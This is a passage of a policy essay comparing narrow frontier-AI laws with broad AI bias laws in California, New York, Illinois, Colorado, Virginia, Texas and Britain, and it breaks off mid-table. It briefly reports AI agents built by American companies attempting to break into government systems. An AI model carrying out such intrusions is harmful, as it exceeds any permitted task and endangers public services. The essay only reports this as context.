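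Like SB 53 after it, the bill also set up a consortium, with seats for unions, ethicists and consumer advocates among others, to plan CalCompute, the public computing service. The March version that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) examined included both CalCompute and a rule that developers and cloud providers publish uniform prices. Neither provision dealt with bias or content, and the pricing rule was later dropped.

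### The amendments and the votes

Wiener's largest set of amendments came in August. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained them on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three co-sponsors. The main changes were these:

| | Before August | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" that a model poses no unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care", the usual test in negligence cases |
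| Civil penalties | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Statements to the state | Under penalty of perjury | No new criminal liability |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, overseen by a nine-member board |
| Fine-tuning | Computing threshold only | Computing threshold plus a $10 million minimum |
| Safety protocols | Sent to the new division | Published with redactions |
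| Prices | Uniform public price schedule | No rule |

Most of these changes reduced the burden on developers, though they also added a duty to publish protocols and subjected auditors to binding state rules. Bustamante, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory, attributes the August amendments to industry advice. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, reports in *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* that several of the changes came from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The catastrophic-risk provisions were weakened to satisfy companies that wanted lighter duties, rather than coalition partners who wanted other clauses.

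The legislature had an earlier chance to widen the bill. In June the Assembly's privacy committee quoted at length from the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, including its passages on discrimination and data privacy, but the committee's amendments still applied only to frontier models. They made outside audits mandatory and removed an exemption for developers who certified their own models as harmless.

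The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy's record of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine while amendments lightened the bill's duties and added no clauses on bias, jobs or content.

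### A broad coalition behind a narrow text

The groups behind the bill were more varied than its contents. Its co-sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which criticised the power of large technology companies. By June, supporters included California's branch of the Service Employees International Union and the Latino Community Foundation. *In Dreamforce 'stunt,' Newsom signs AI bills to rein in election misinformation* later listed the National Organization for Women among the groups urging Newsom to sign, along with youth groups and doctors. Many leaders and members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also signed a letter to him. If any of these groups asked for a clause on its own main concern, it did not get one, except perhaps the unions, which got seats on the CalCompute consortium.

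The opponents in June fit less well with the idea that a frontier-only bill gives few organisations a reason to fight it. The privacy committee listed 19 registered opponents. Some were obvious, such as the technology trade groups TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. But the list also included the California Land Title Association, the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance and the Flasher Barricade Association, whose members were very unlikely to spend $100 million training a model. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote for a coalition of trade associations and argued that the bill would harm start-ups and research. Business groups can evidently mobilise members whom a bill does not bind, so the number of companies with legal duties is a poor predictor of the size of the opposition.

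### What Newsom objected to

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) made three complaints about the bill's coverage. First, by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. Second, it ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. Third, it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

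These complaints would require different changes to the bill. A lawmaker could address the first by covering smaller models that might help someone build a weapon, and the bill would still be solely about catastrophic risk. The second is closer to the concerns of AI ethics advocates, since bills on hiring, credit and health care usually deal with critical decisions and sensitive data. Addressing the third would mean less regulation. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener summed up the veto message as finding that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far".

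The third complaint also describes the bill rather loosely. A big enough model that wrote recipes would have been covered, but its developer's duties concerned mass casualties and damage on that scale. The privacy committee had called the requirements "not onerous" and close to what developers already said they did.

Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that safety protocols "must be adopted", and that a California-only approach might be justified if it rested on evidence. His criticism that the bill was too narrow was mostly about which systems it covered and how people used them. He never asked for the same bill to cover deepfakes or discrimination.

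### Other explanations for the veto

*Fear for California's economy* has the most direct support, because Newsom voiced it himself before he decided. On 17 September, twelve days before the veto, he said of the state's position in AI, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that" (Bloomberg, *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill*, 2024). He opened the argument in his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

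*Industry opposition* was heavy. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall, and that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on state lobbying in the first half of 2024. The lobbying figure also covers dozens of other policies and ends before the main fight over the bill.

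The industry's money and access show that it could make its case, but not that it decided the outcome. That year Newsom also signed SB 976, which limits addictive social media feeds for children, over the objections of trade groups representing Meta, Google and others. On SB 1047, he told the Los Angeles Times that "it depends on who the last person on the call was", which suggests he was open to persuasion until late. Thad Kousser, a political scientist quoted by KQED, gave a more modest account of the industry's influence. Few people in Sacramento could predict the bill's technical effects, and many in the industry were calling it dangerous, so a veto may have looked like the safer choice.

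*Opposition from Democrats in Congress* made a veto politically easier for Newsom, and some of them also complained that the bill was too narrow. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, told Wiener in a letter of 7 August that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, sexual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). A group of California House Democrats led by Lofgren repeated the point on 15 August in a letter quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" in a statement reported in Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). These criticisms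 resemble parts of Newsom's later veto message, but nobody has shown that they changed his mind.

Liability was a major concern for the bill's opponents. The Chamber of Commerce objected that developers would be liable for failing to foresee and block other people's misuse of their models. Lofgren feared that this liability would lead companies to stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. In his veto message, Newsom didn't object to lawsuits or penalties, and he called for "severe consequences for bad actors". If liability contributed to the veto, it was probably by motivating the people who lobbied him.

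The remaining explanation is the one Newsom gave, that the bill's coverage was too narrow. The evidence for it is that he put it in writing and that members of his own party had made a similar argument for weeks. But Wiener said the governor's office had given him no such input while there was time to change the bill. By contrast, when Newsom vetoed a driverless-truck bill that same weekend, he said he had offered amendments that were not accepted. A year later, he signed SB 53, which also covers only frontier models but imposes lighter duties. It is hard to see why he would do that if narrow coverage had been the decisive problem.

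Newsom's stated reason also overlaps with industry pressure. In June, the Chamber of Commerce's coalition had objected that the bill "regulates AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications", much like Newsom's second complaint. In August, the chamber publicised Lofgren's letter, including her list of neglected harms (CalChamber, 2024). Opponents can use an argument about neglected harms without wanting any new rules on those harms. The evidence best fits the view that Newsom worried about losing AI companies, heard that worry from people he trusted, and used the bill's narrow coverage as a respectable reason to veto it.

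### The bills Newsom signed instead

In the 30 days before the veto, Newsom signed many other AI bills. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) gives the total as 17 but lists 18. Several of the bills dealt with deepfakes. SB 926 made it a crime to distribute realistic sexual images of an identifiable person in ways that cause serious distress, and AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. AB 2013 required AI developers to post information about their training data. SB 942, the watermarking law, required developers of certain generative systems to mark their systems' output and offer tools for detecting it. Other bills covered performers' digital likenesses, health insurers' use of AI and AI lessons in schools.

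The veto is weak evidence that present harms crowded out catastrophic risk. The bills on present harms were separate from SB 1047, and a governor can sign as many bills as he likes. SB 1047 also drew plenty of attention, and Newsom said it had "created its own weather system" of interest in California and beyond. The other bills did help him defend the veto. In his veto message, he cited the "over a dozen bills" on specific, known risks that he had just signed, so he could reject SB 1047 without appearing to neglect AI. Those who fear diverted effort expect politicians to use other bills this way, but Newsom's public justification may not have been his reason for the veto.

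A lighter burden on industry is the more plausible explanation, and SB 896 is the best evidence for it. Newsom signed this bill on the day he vetoed SB 1047. It requires a state office to assess the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including, according to the governor's office, threats that could lead to mass casualties. SB 896 overlaps with SB 1047 in subject, but it gives most of the work to the government and doesn't require any company to hold back a model. The burden on industry doesn't explain everything, because AB 2013, SB 942 and AB 2655 all bind technology companies, but a duty to disclose data or label an image is far lighter than a ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

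### Whether a broader bill would have done better

Even if Wiener had added the rules on discrimination and deepfakes that Lofgren listed, most of the objections in her letter would still have applied. She also argued that the science of testing was immature, that open models would suffer and that companies might leave the state. After the veto, she said in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that the issue belonged at the federal level. She liked SB 1047's whistleblower protections and CalCompute, the one section clearly unrelated to catastrophic risk. Newsom already worried about a chilling effect, and rules on automated decisions would have given him more reason to worry because they would have bound many more businesses. The veto message is therefore poor evidence that a broad bill would have become law.

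SB 1047 is equally poor evidence for the fear of dilution. Its frontier duties shrank even though nobody added a bias or content clause that could have lost it votes. The dispute also didn't follow party lines, since Pelosi opposed the bill and Musk, who had moved to the right, supported it. Because no one tried a broad version, the case cannot show what such a clause would have done. It does show that leaving out other harms has its own drawback, because Democrats could oppose the bill in the name of people whom AI was already hurting.

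There is also a little evidence about whether partners leave a coalition once they have their own law. Newsom had already signed two bills on digital replicas of performers when he vetoed SB 1047, yet SAG-AFTRA responded to the veto by calling regulation for AI safety "urgent". But a statement takes little effort, and the union never had to choose between its own protections and the frontier duties, which were in separate bills.

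## State laws after SB 1047: narrow frontier laws and broad bias laws

On the face of it, narrow state AI bills do better than broad ones. Newsom signed SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the original. New York and Illinois then enacted laws that apply only to frontier AI. The broad bills targeted AI bias. Colorado passed one in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect, Virginia's governor vetoed a similar one, and a Texas lawmaker removed most of the duties on businesses from a third bill.

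The bias bills were broad mainly because they covered many organisations. Colorado's and Virginia's dealt only with discrimination, and none of the three contained frontier duties. Their troubles are therefore not direct evidence of what happens to frontier duties in a package bill. The bias bills and the frontier laws also differed in how much they required of companies, which may explain the results better than scope does.

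### SB 53: the same scope with lighter duties

Scott Wiener's SB 53, like his earlier SB 1047, addresses catastrophic risk from frontier models. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers.

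Wiener left out of SB 53 most of what companies had fought in SB 1047, including its reasonable-care test and its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* puts SB 53's maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047's penalties would have risen with the cost of training a model. An earlier draft of SB 53 also required outside audits, but Wiener dropped that requirement before the final votes.

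Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, while OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that lawmakers made significant changes to SB 53 at AI developers' request. The campaign for the bill looked much like the one for SB 1047. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills, and nobody widened the text to cover bias or content.

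SB 1047 and SB 53 offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the American record. They had the same author, state and governor, and nearly the same scope, but SB 53 imposed lighter duties and became law. Other conditions had also changed. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier models, whose report made it somewhat easier politically for him to sign a new bill, and the industry was no longer united in opposition.

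In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) approves of SB 53's lighter duties but points out that they let a company comply without saying much. The framework from Elon Musk's company xAI complies even though it describes the company's precautions in cursory, general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide.

### New York's RAISE Act

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, introduced the RAISE Act with a memo listing four things AI companies should do: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. Lawmakers removed the third-party audits and the whistleblower section before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). They removed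 the whistleblower section because Bores's office believed that New York's labour law already covered most of it.

The bill that reached Governor Kathy Hochul was still much tougher than SB 53. It banned developers from releasing a model they had found to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. New York governors can offer to sign a bill on condition that the legislature promptly amends it. Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace nearly the whole text with California's, and reportedly threatened to veto the bill otherwise.

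The final deal removed the ban on unsafe releases and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. It also removed "distilled" models, smaller systems trained to imitate a larger one, from the law's coverage. The amended law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with $500 million in revenue, a test that replaced one based on spending on computing power. Route Fifty notes that the revenue test could miss companies that raise billions from investors but earn little, as well as some Chinese developers.

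Bores and the Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, still won some concessions. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe it has happened, and must describe their safety plans "in detail". A new office in the state's financial regulator, funded by developers, can write further rules. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

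None of this bargaining concerned bias, jobs or children. Hochul objected to the breadth of the duties on developers, criticizing "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" in a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The bill's sponsors say in a press release, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists spent millions trying to kill or weaken it. The sponsors had an interest in saying so, but Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, also links the cuts to industry pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the version Hochul accepted.

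The bill's narrow scope therefore gave the frontier duties little protection. They lost their strongest parts even though the bill contained almost nothing else, and there was no coalition partner's clause that weakening them could have saved.

### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois moved much faster. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed the substance of SB 315 on 11 May 2026 as an amendment to a dormant bill. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 ten days later, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May, according to LegiScan. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

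Most of the law's duties match California's and New York's, but it also requires annual audits, which make it an exception to the pattern of lighter duties. The auditor mainly checks whether a company has complied with the law's transparency rules and its own framework. Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI, a non-profit that helped shape the bill, explained in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) that a developer could promise to do four things and do all four, and the auditor would confirm it even if the model was still dangerous. Bullock adds that companies choose and pay their auditors, which rewards auditors who cause little trouble. The act forbids making payment depend on the result, but Illinois has no explicit power to write more detailed auditing rules.

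OpenAI and Anthropic testified for the bill, but some trade groups objected to its audits. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called them an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). The duty begins at $500 million in revenue, so this objection is weak, although Kudon also argued that more companies would reach that threshold as the industry grows. TechNet objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards.

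Republicans had a more practical complaint. John Curran, their Senate leader, said nothing in the first version would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Edly-Allen's amendments set qualifications for auditors, clarified that the law creates no civil liability, and moved a deadline from 2027 to 2028. Curran became a co-sponsor. Schweikert reports that the state's emergency management agency, Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans had requested the amendments.

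The coalition that mattered in Illinois included AI safety advocates, Republicans and two of the largest developers. Although it was broad, none of its members asked for a clause on another subject. In return for their support, they wanted clearer wording and more time.

Other frontier bills in the same legislature stalled. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. On 22 May, the day after passing SB 315, the Senate sent that bill back to the Assignments Committee, along with Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312*, an earlier bill with the same title as SB 315. Much of SB3312's content had just passed in SB 315.

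### Colorado, Virginia and Texas

Colorado's SB 24-205 was the first broad state law on algorithmic discrimination. It covered AI used in important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, health care and education, and it required both developers and the organisations using their systems to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. The organisations using the systems also had to assess each high-risk use, run a risk-management programme, notify the people affected and let them correct errors and appeal.

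Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it in May 2024 but asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They failed to agree during the regular 2025 session. In a special session that year, several competing bills died before lawmakers delayed the law to 30 June 2026, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* recounts. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed the old law and replaced it with a lighter one that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

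The new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, it still requires disclosure of the use of AI in consequential decisions, as well as record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Colorado still regulates many organisations that use AI, so the new law keeps some of the old one's breadth without its strongest duties.

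The federal government also put pressure on Colorado's law. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws named the statute, and Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that the federal government joined a lawsuit by xAI claiming that it was unconstitutional. The rewrite also left out a provision on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) that the Justice Department had challenged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). The administration's decision to single out a bias law by name gives some support to the fear of partisan coding. But Polis, a Democrat, had already expressed doubts about the law in 2024, before Trump returned to office.

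Virginia's HB 2094 followed Colorado's model, including the duty of reasonable care. The Democratic-controlled legislature passed it in February 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it the next month, arguing that it would burden start-ups and drive away jobs and investment.

Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative in Texas, filed the first version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) in December 2024, with duties of care and impact assessments much like Colorado's. In March 2025 he replaced it with a far less demanding bill, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June. The law forbids companies from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the law, unequal results alone do not prove intent. It also bans systems intended to encourage self-harm or crime, and stops government agencies from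 using AI for social scoring. TRAIGA covers more subjects than Colorado's law, but it passed in a Republican state once its duties on ordinary businesses had been reduced.

New York's legislature considered both kinds of bill in 2025. According to FastDemocracy's *Relates to the development and use of certain artificial intelligence systems*, the state Senate passed S1169, a bill against algorithmic discrimination, by 51 to 8 on 12 June 2025. The legislature approved the RAISE Act, a frontier bill, that same month, but S1169 died in the Assembly. The Senate passed S1169 again in June 2026, by 48 to 13, and returned it to the Assembly. The RAISE Act clearly did better, but S1169 was also more demanding. According to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 1169*, it required independent audits of high-risk systems and let individuals sue, while the RAISE Act gives individuals no right to sue.

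### Scope against strength

One way to tell the two explanations apart is to check whether a bill held companies to a standard of conduct they didn't set themselves. A duty of reasonable care does this, but a duty to publish a plan and follow it lets the company set most of the standard.

| Bill | Whom it binds | Outside standard | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | A few developers | Reasonable care | The governor vetoed it |
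| California SB 53 | A few developers | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 text | A few developers | No release at unreasonable risk | The governor insisted on a rewrite |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | A few developers | None | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | A few developers | None, though auditors check compliance | Main duties start in 2028 |
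| Colorado SB 24-205 | Many organisations | Reasonable care | Lawmakers repealed it before it took effect |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Many organisations | None, beyond rules on notices and records | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Virginia HB 2094 | Many organisations | Reasonable care | The governor vetoed it |
| Texas TRAIGA, first version | Many organisations | Reasonable care | The sponsor replaced it |
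| Texas TRAIGA, final version | Many organisations | A ban on certain intentional harms | In force since January 2026 |

Some narrow frontier bills and some broad bias bills have succeeded, and others of each kind have failed, so scope poorly predicts which bills survive. Whether a bill holds companies to an outside standard of care is a much better predictor. Every version that required companies to be careful enough or to avoid unreasonable risk failed or lost that rule before it took effect. The versions that survived rely on disclosure, on promises that companies write themselves, or on a ban that requires proof of intent.

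The pattern is suggestive, but the ten rows are closer to three or four independent cases, because they come from at most six states and lawmakers copied text from one another. Strong opposition can also cause both the fate of a strict bill and the survival of its lighter successor, since a sponsor who expects a veto will cut the duties.

Several other differences favour the frontier laws. All three came from states with Democratic governors, while Republicans governed Virginia and Texas. Their sponsors had seen SB 1047 fail and knew roughly what a governor would accept, whereas Colorado's lawmakers went first. Illinois voted weeks after Anthropic said its Mythos model was too dangerous to release to the public, which lawmakers and witnesses cited. Large developers had also come to prefer a common state standard to a patchwork, and no similar group of employers or banks campaigned for a bias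 law. The frontier laws are also newer. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the Illinois audits have not begun, so legislators could still delay or repeal these laws, as Colorado's did with theirs.

A bill's scope probably matters because it affects how many opponents the bill has. The sponsor of a bill that binds a handful of developers can win over the most important ones one at a time, as Edly-Allen did, but nobody can do that with thousands of employers. Still, regulating only a few companies does not protect a bill if those companies and their investors are determined to fight it, as happened with SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act.

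### Attaching frontier duties to a bias law

If AI safety advocates had put SB 53's duties into Colorado's 2024 law, the start date for those duties would have moved from February 2026 to June 2026 and then to January 2027, a year later than in California. The duties would have been part of a statute that the president named and xAI challenged in court, and legislators would have reopened them at least twice. They might still have survived, because the replacement law kept the original's disclosure rules and SB 53 consists largely of disclosure. The most likely loss would have been a delay of a year or more. In Virginia the veto would have stopped them, and in New York they would have waited in the Assembly with S1169.

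The possible gains from a partnership are harder to find in these cases. The frontier bills didn't need extra votes in Illinois. In New York the main obstacle was the governor, and a bias clause would not have addressed the governor's objections. A partnership might have helped with audits. The RAISE Act lost its audit requirement before it passed, yet 51 New York senators voted that month for a bias bill that required audits. Gounardes, the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, voted for the bias bill both times. Groups from both camps could have defended audits together while keeping the bills separate, though support for auditing hiring software does not guarantee support for auditing frontier models.

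Bills that combined frontier duties with another subject paired them with child protection rather than bias. One was HB 286, which Dossier attacked. Another, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261*, would have required frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish a "public safety and child protection plan" and given the public a way to report safety incidents. The Illinois Senate sent it to its panel on AI and social media in February 2026. Five months later, Illinois enacted frontier duties in SB 315, which has no section on children.

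Illinois Democrats wanted to regulate more than catastrophic risk. SB 315 was one of eight AI bills they announced in May 2026. The others, described in the Daily Herald's *Illinois Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate AI*, covered suicidal teenagers' use of chatbots, customer-service bots, ticket-buying bots, the sale of personal data, AI grading and facial recognition in schools. Republicans let the facial recognition ban out of committee, though Curran objected that it could make schools less safe. Because the bills were separate, he could oppose that ban without holding up SB 315, which he went on to co-sponsor.

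## Britain's promised frontier AI bill and the widening of the AI summits

The British government promised a bill covering only frontier AI in 2024 and reportedly decided a year later to widen it, before publishing any text. The international AI summits that Britain launched in 2023 also expanded from catastrophic risk to investment, jobs and access to technology. In both cases catastrophic risk became less prominent as the agenda grew, as people who fear dilution would expect. But ministers started postponing the bill before anyone reported a plan to widen it, and the summits' host governments did more than any campaign group to change their agenda.

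### The promise and the first delays

Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and, in the same pledge, a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes (quoted in Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*).

Labour won, and in July 2024 it put a weaker version of its promise in the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws. The government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, but BusinessCloud reported that it did not announce an AI bill. That autumn, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a bill would turn companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties. According to the Guardian, ministers had in mind a short, narrow bill that would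 make companies hand over their models to the government's AI institute for testing.

In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to stay in step with the new Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June it reported that Kyle now planned a "comprehensive" bill covering copyright as well as safety. He would not introduce it until the next session of Parliament, at least a year after the original bill was due. The first reported delay therefore came about four months before the reported widening, and the reasons given for it did not involve copyright.

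### How copyright became involved

The copyright dispute began separately from the frontier AI bill. In late 2024 the government consulted on letting AI companies train their models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that Britain's creative industries strongly opposed the idea, partly because there was no agreed technical way to opt out. In mid-2025 the House of Lords tried to use a data bill to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used.

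Kyle's wider AI bill became public while the Commons and the Lords were still fighting over the data bill. A promise to deal with copyright later may have helped ministers get the data bill through. If so, ministers widened the frontier bill themselves, under pressure from artists and members of the Lords. No bargain between artists and AI safety advocates was reported, so the bill was widened without a broad coalition behind it.

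Events in 2026 offer a rough test of whether copyright was delaying the frontier rules. In March the government published a report that abandoned the broad training exception, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons explains in *AI View* (2026), and put off wider copyright reform. Ministers could then have returned to their short bill, but the King's Speech of 13 May contained no AI bill. It did include a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let companies test AI tools with fewer safeguards under controlled conditions, according to *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* (Figueiredo, 2026). When members of the Lords asked about AI legislation in July, the government pointed to that bill.

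The test is imperfect, because the government had postponed the copyright dispute without settling it. The Lords had already shown they would attach copyright clauses to a bill on another subject, and a frontier bill would have given them an even better opportunity. Ministers may have held back a narrow bill because they expected Parliament to widen it. If so, AI safety advocates could not prevent this kind of dilution by choosing their partners carefully.

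### Why ministers went cold

Jirotka and Grieman (2025), two researchers who study responsible technology, offered a simpler explanation in the New Statesman, writing that the government seemed afraid of "hobbling a potential cash cow". Ministers had published an action plan on the economic opportunities of AI in January 2025.

In a written answer in January 2026, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, refused to speculate about future legislation. He said regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. This principle suits hiring software or medical devices, but Labour's original promise was about the few systems that might be dangerous before anyone used them for a particular purpose.

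Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister later that year and gave Narayan, now minister for AI, a seat in the cabinet. Pressure for a frontier law grew after AI agents built by American companies tried to break into government systems in several countries. Narayan replied that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the necessary power supply and data centres and because its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

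John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that this overstated the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer that copies their work without permission, but the copying is unlikely to be a crime. Breese also reports that the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim about the training of an image generator because there was no evidence that it took place in Britain. Copyright law is therefore a poor substitute for a frontier AI law, since it does little about models that companies train abroad. Ministers had once planned to add copyright to the frontier bill, but Narayan was now citing copyright law as a reason not to have a bill.

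On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a different reason. He told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it regulated frontier AI by law, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent tests before release. He argued that risks would not disappear just because Parliament passed a law, Corbett (2026) reports in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. Constantin adds that officials feared the government's AI institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

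Liam Byrne, a Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. California's experience partly supports him, because the large developers did not leave when SB 53 came into force. But SB 53 is less demanding than compulsory testing, and Britain has less leverage over those developers than California, where many of them are based.

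US policy and hopes for growth explain the delay better than copyright does. Both reasons appeared in the first reports of a delay, and Reynolds's fear of losing American models is closely related. Copyright probably delayed the bill further in 2025, when ministers tied the two subjects together. A campaign with a narrow demand did not overcome ministers' reluctance. By the end of 2025, ControlAI had more than 100 members of both chambers calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, and a year later there was still no bill.

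### Frontier rules inside a cybersecurity bill

As of early December 2026, the government had neither introduced nor committed to a frontier AI bill. On 1 December, after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that probably used AI tools, Prime Minister Burnham proposed four principles, including human control and independent verification. Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, notes that Burnham promised no new laws to enforce them.

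Two weeks earlier, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had listed ten gaps in Britain's rules in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). For example, the government has no legal power to demand access to models, companies do not have to report AI incidents, and nobody has adequate powers to halt a dangerous release. The committee's Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members recommended using five approaches together, arguing that none would be enough alone. These include a duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, and criminal penalties for people who misuse models. The programme is broad, but most of its detail concerns frontier AI.

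Meanwhile, ministers were adding to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and protects essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. On 12 October 2026, Narayan told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that the government was considering how the bill could help with loss of control as well as cyberattacks. He suggested that organisations might have to report near misses. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) left the details to later talks with parliamentarians, technical experts and operators of essential services.

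The government proposed an amendment a week later, and commentators disagreed about its reach. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a modest power to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with further rules to follow after consultation. But *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) argues that ministers would gain very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

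Even on the modest reading, frontier provisions have got further in this wider bill than they ever did in Labour's promised frontier-only bill. The government has reasons to pass it whatever Parliament thinks about superintelligence, because hospitals and water companies need protection from hackers. But the amendment may achieve little. If Smith is right about its reach, ministers would still have to choose to use the power, and Reynolds's remarks in December suggest that they don't intend to require testing before release.

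Labour did act on the other half of its manifesto pledge. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan took credit for banning the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and for announcing a ban on social media for under-16s. This looks like the drift Leicht warned about. But a ban on making such images burdens frontier developers far less than compulsory testing would, and that difference may explain the contrast, as it did in California.

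### Four summits

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government was in power. The declarations and commitments changed a great deal over the next three meetings:

| Summit | Catastrophic risk in the declarations | Main commitments |
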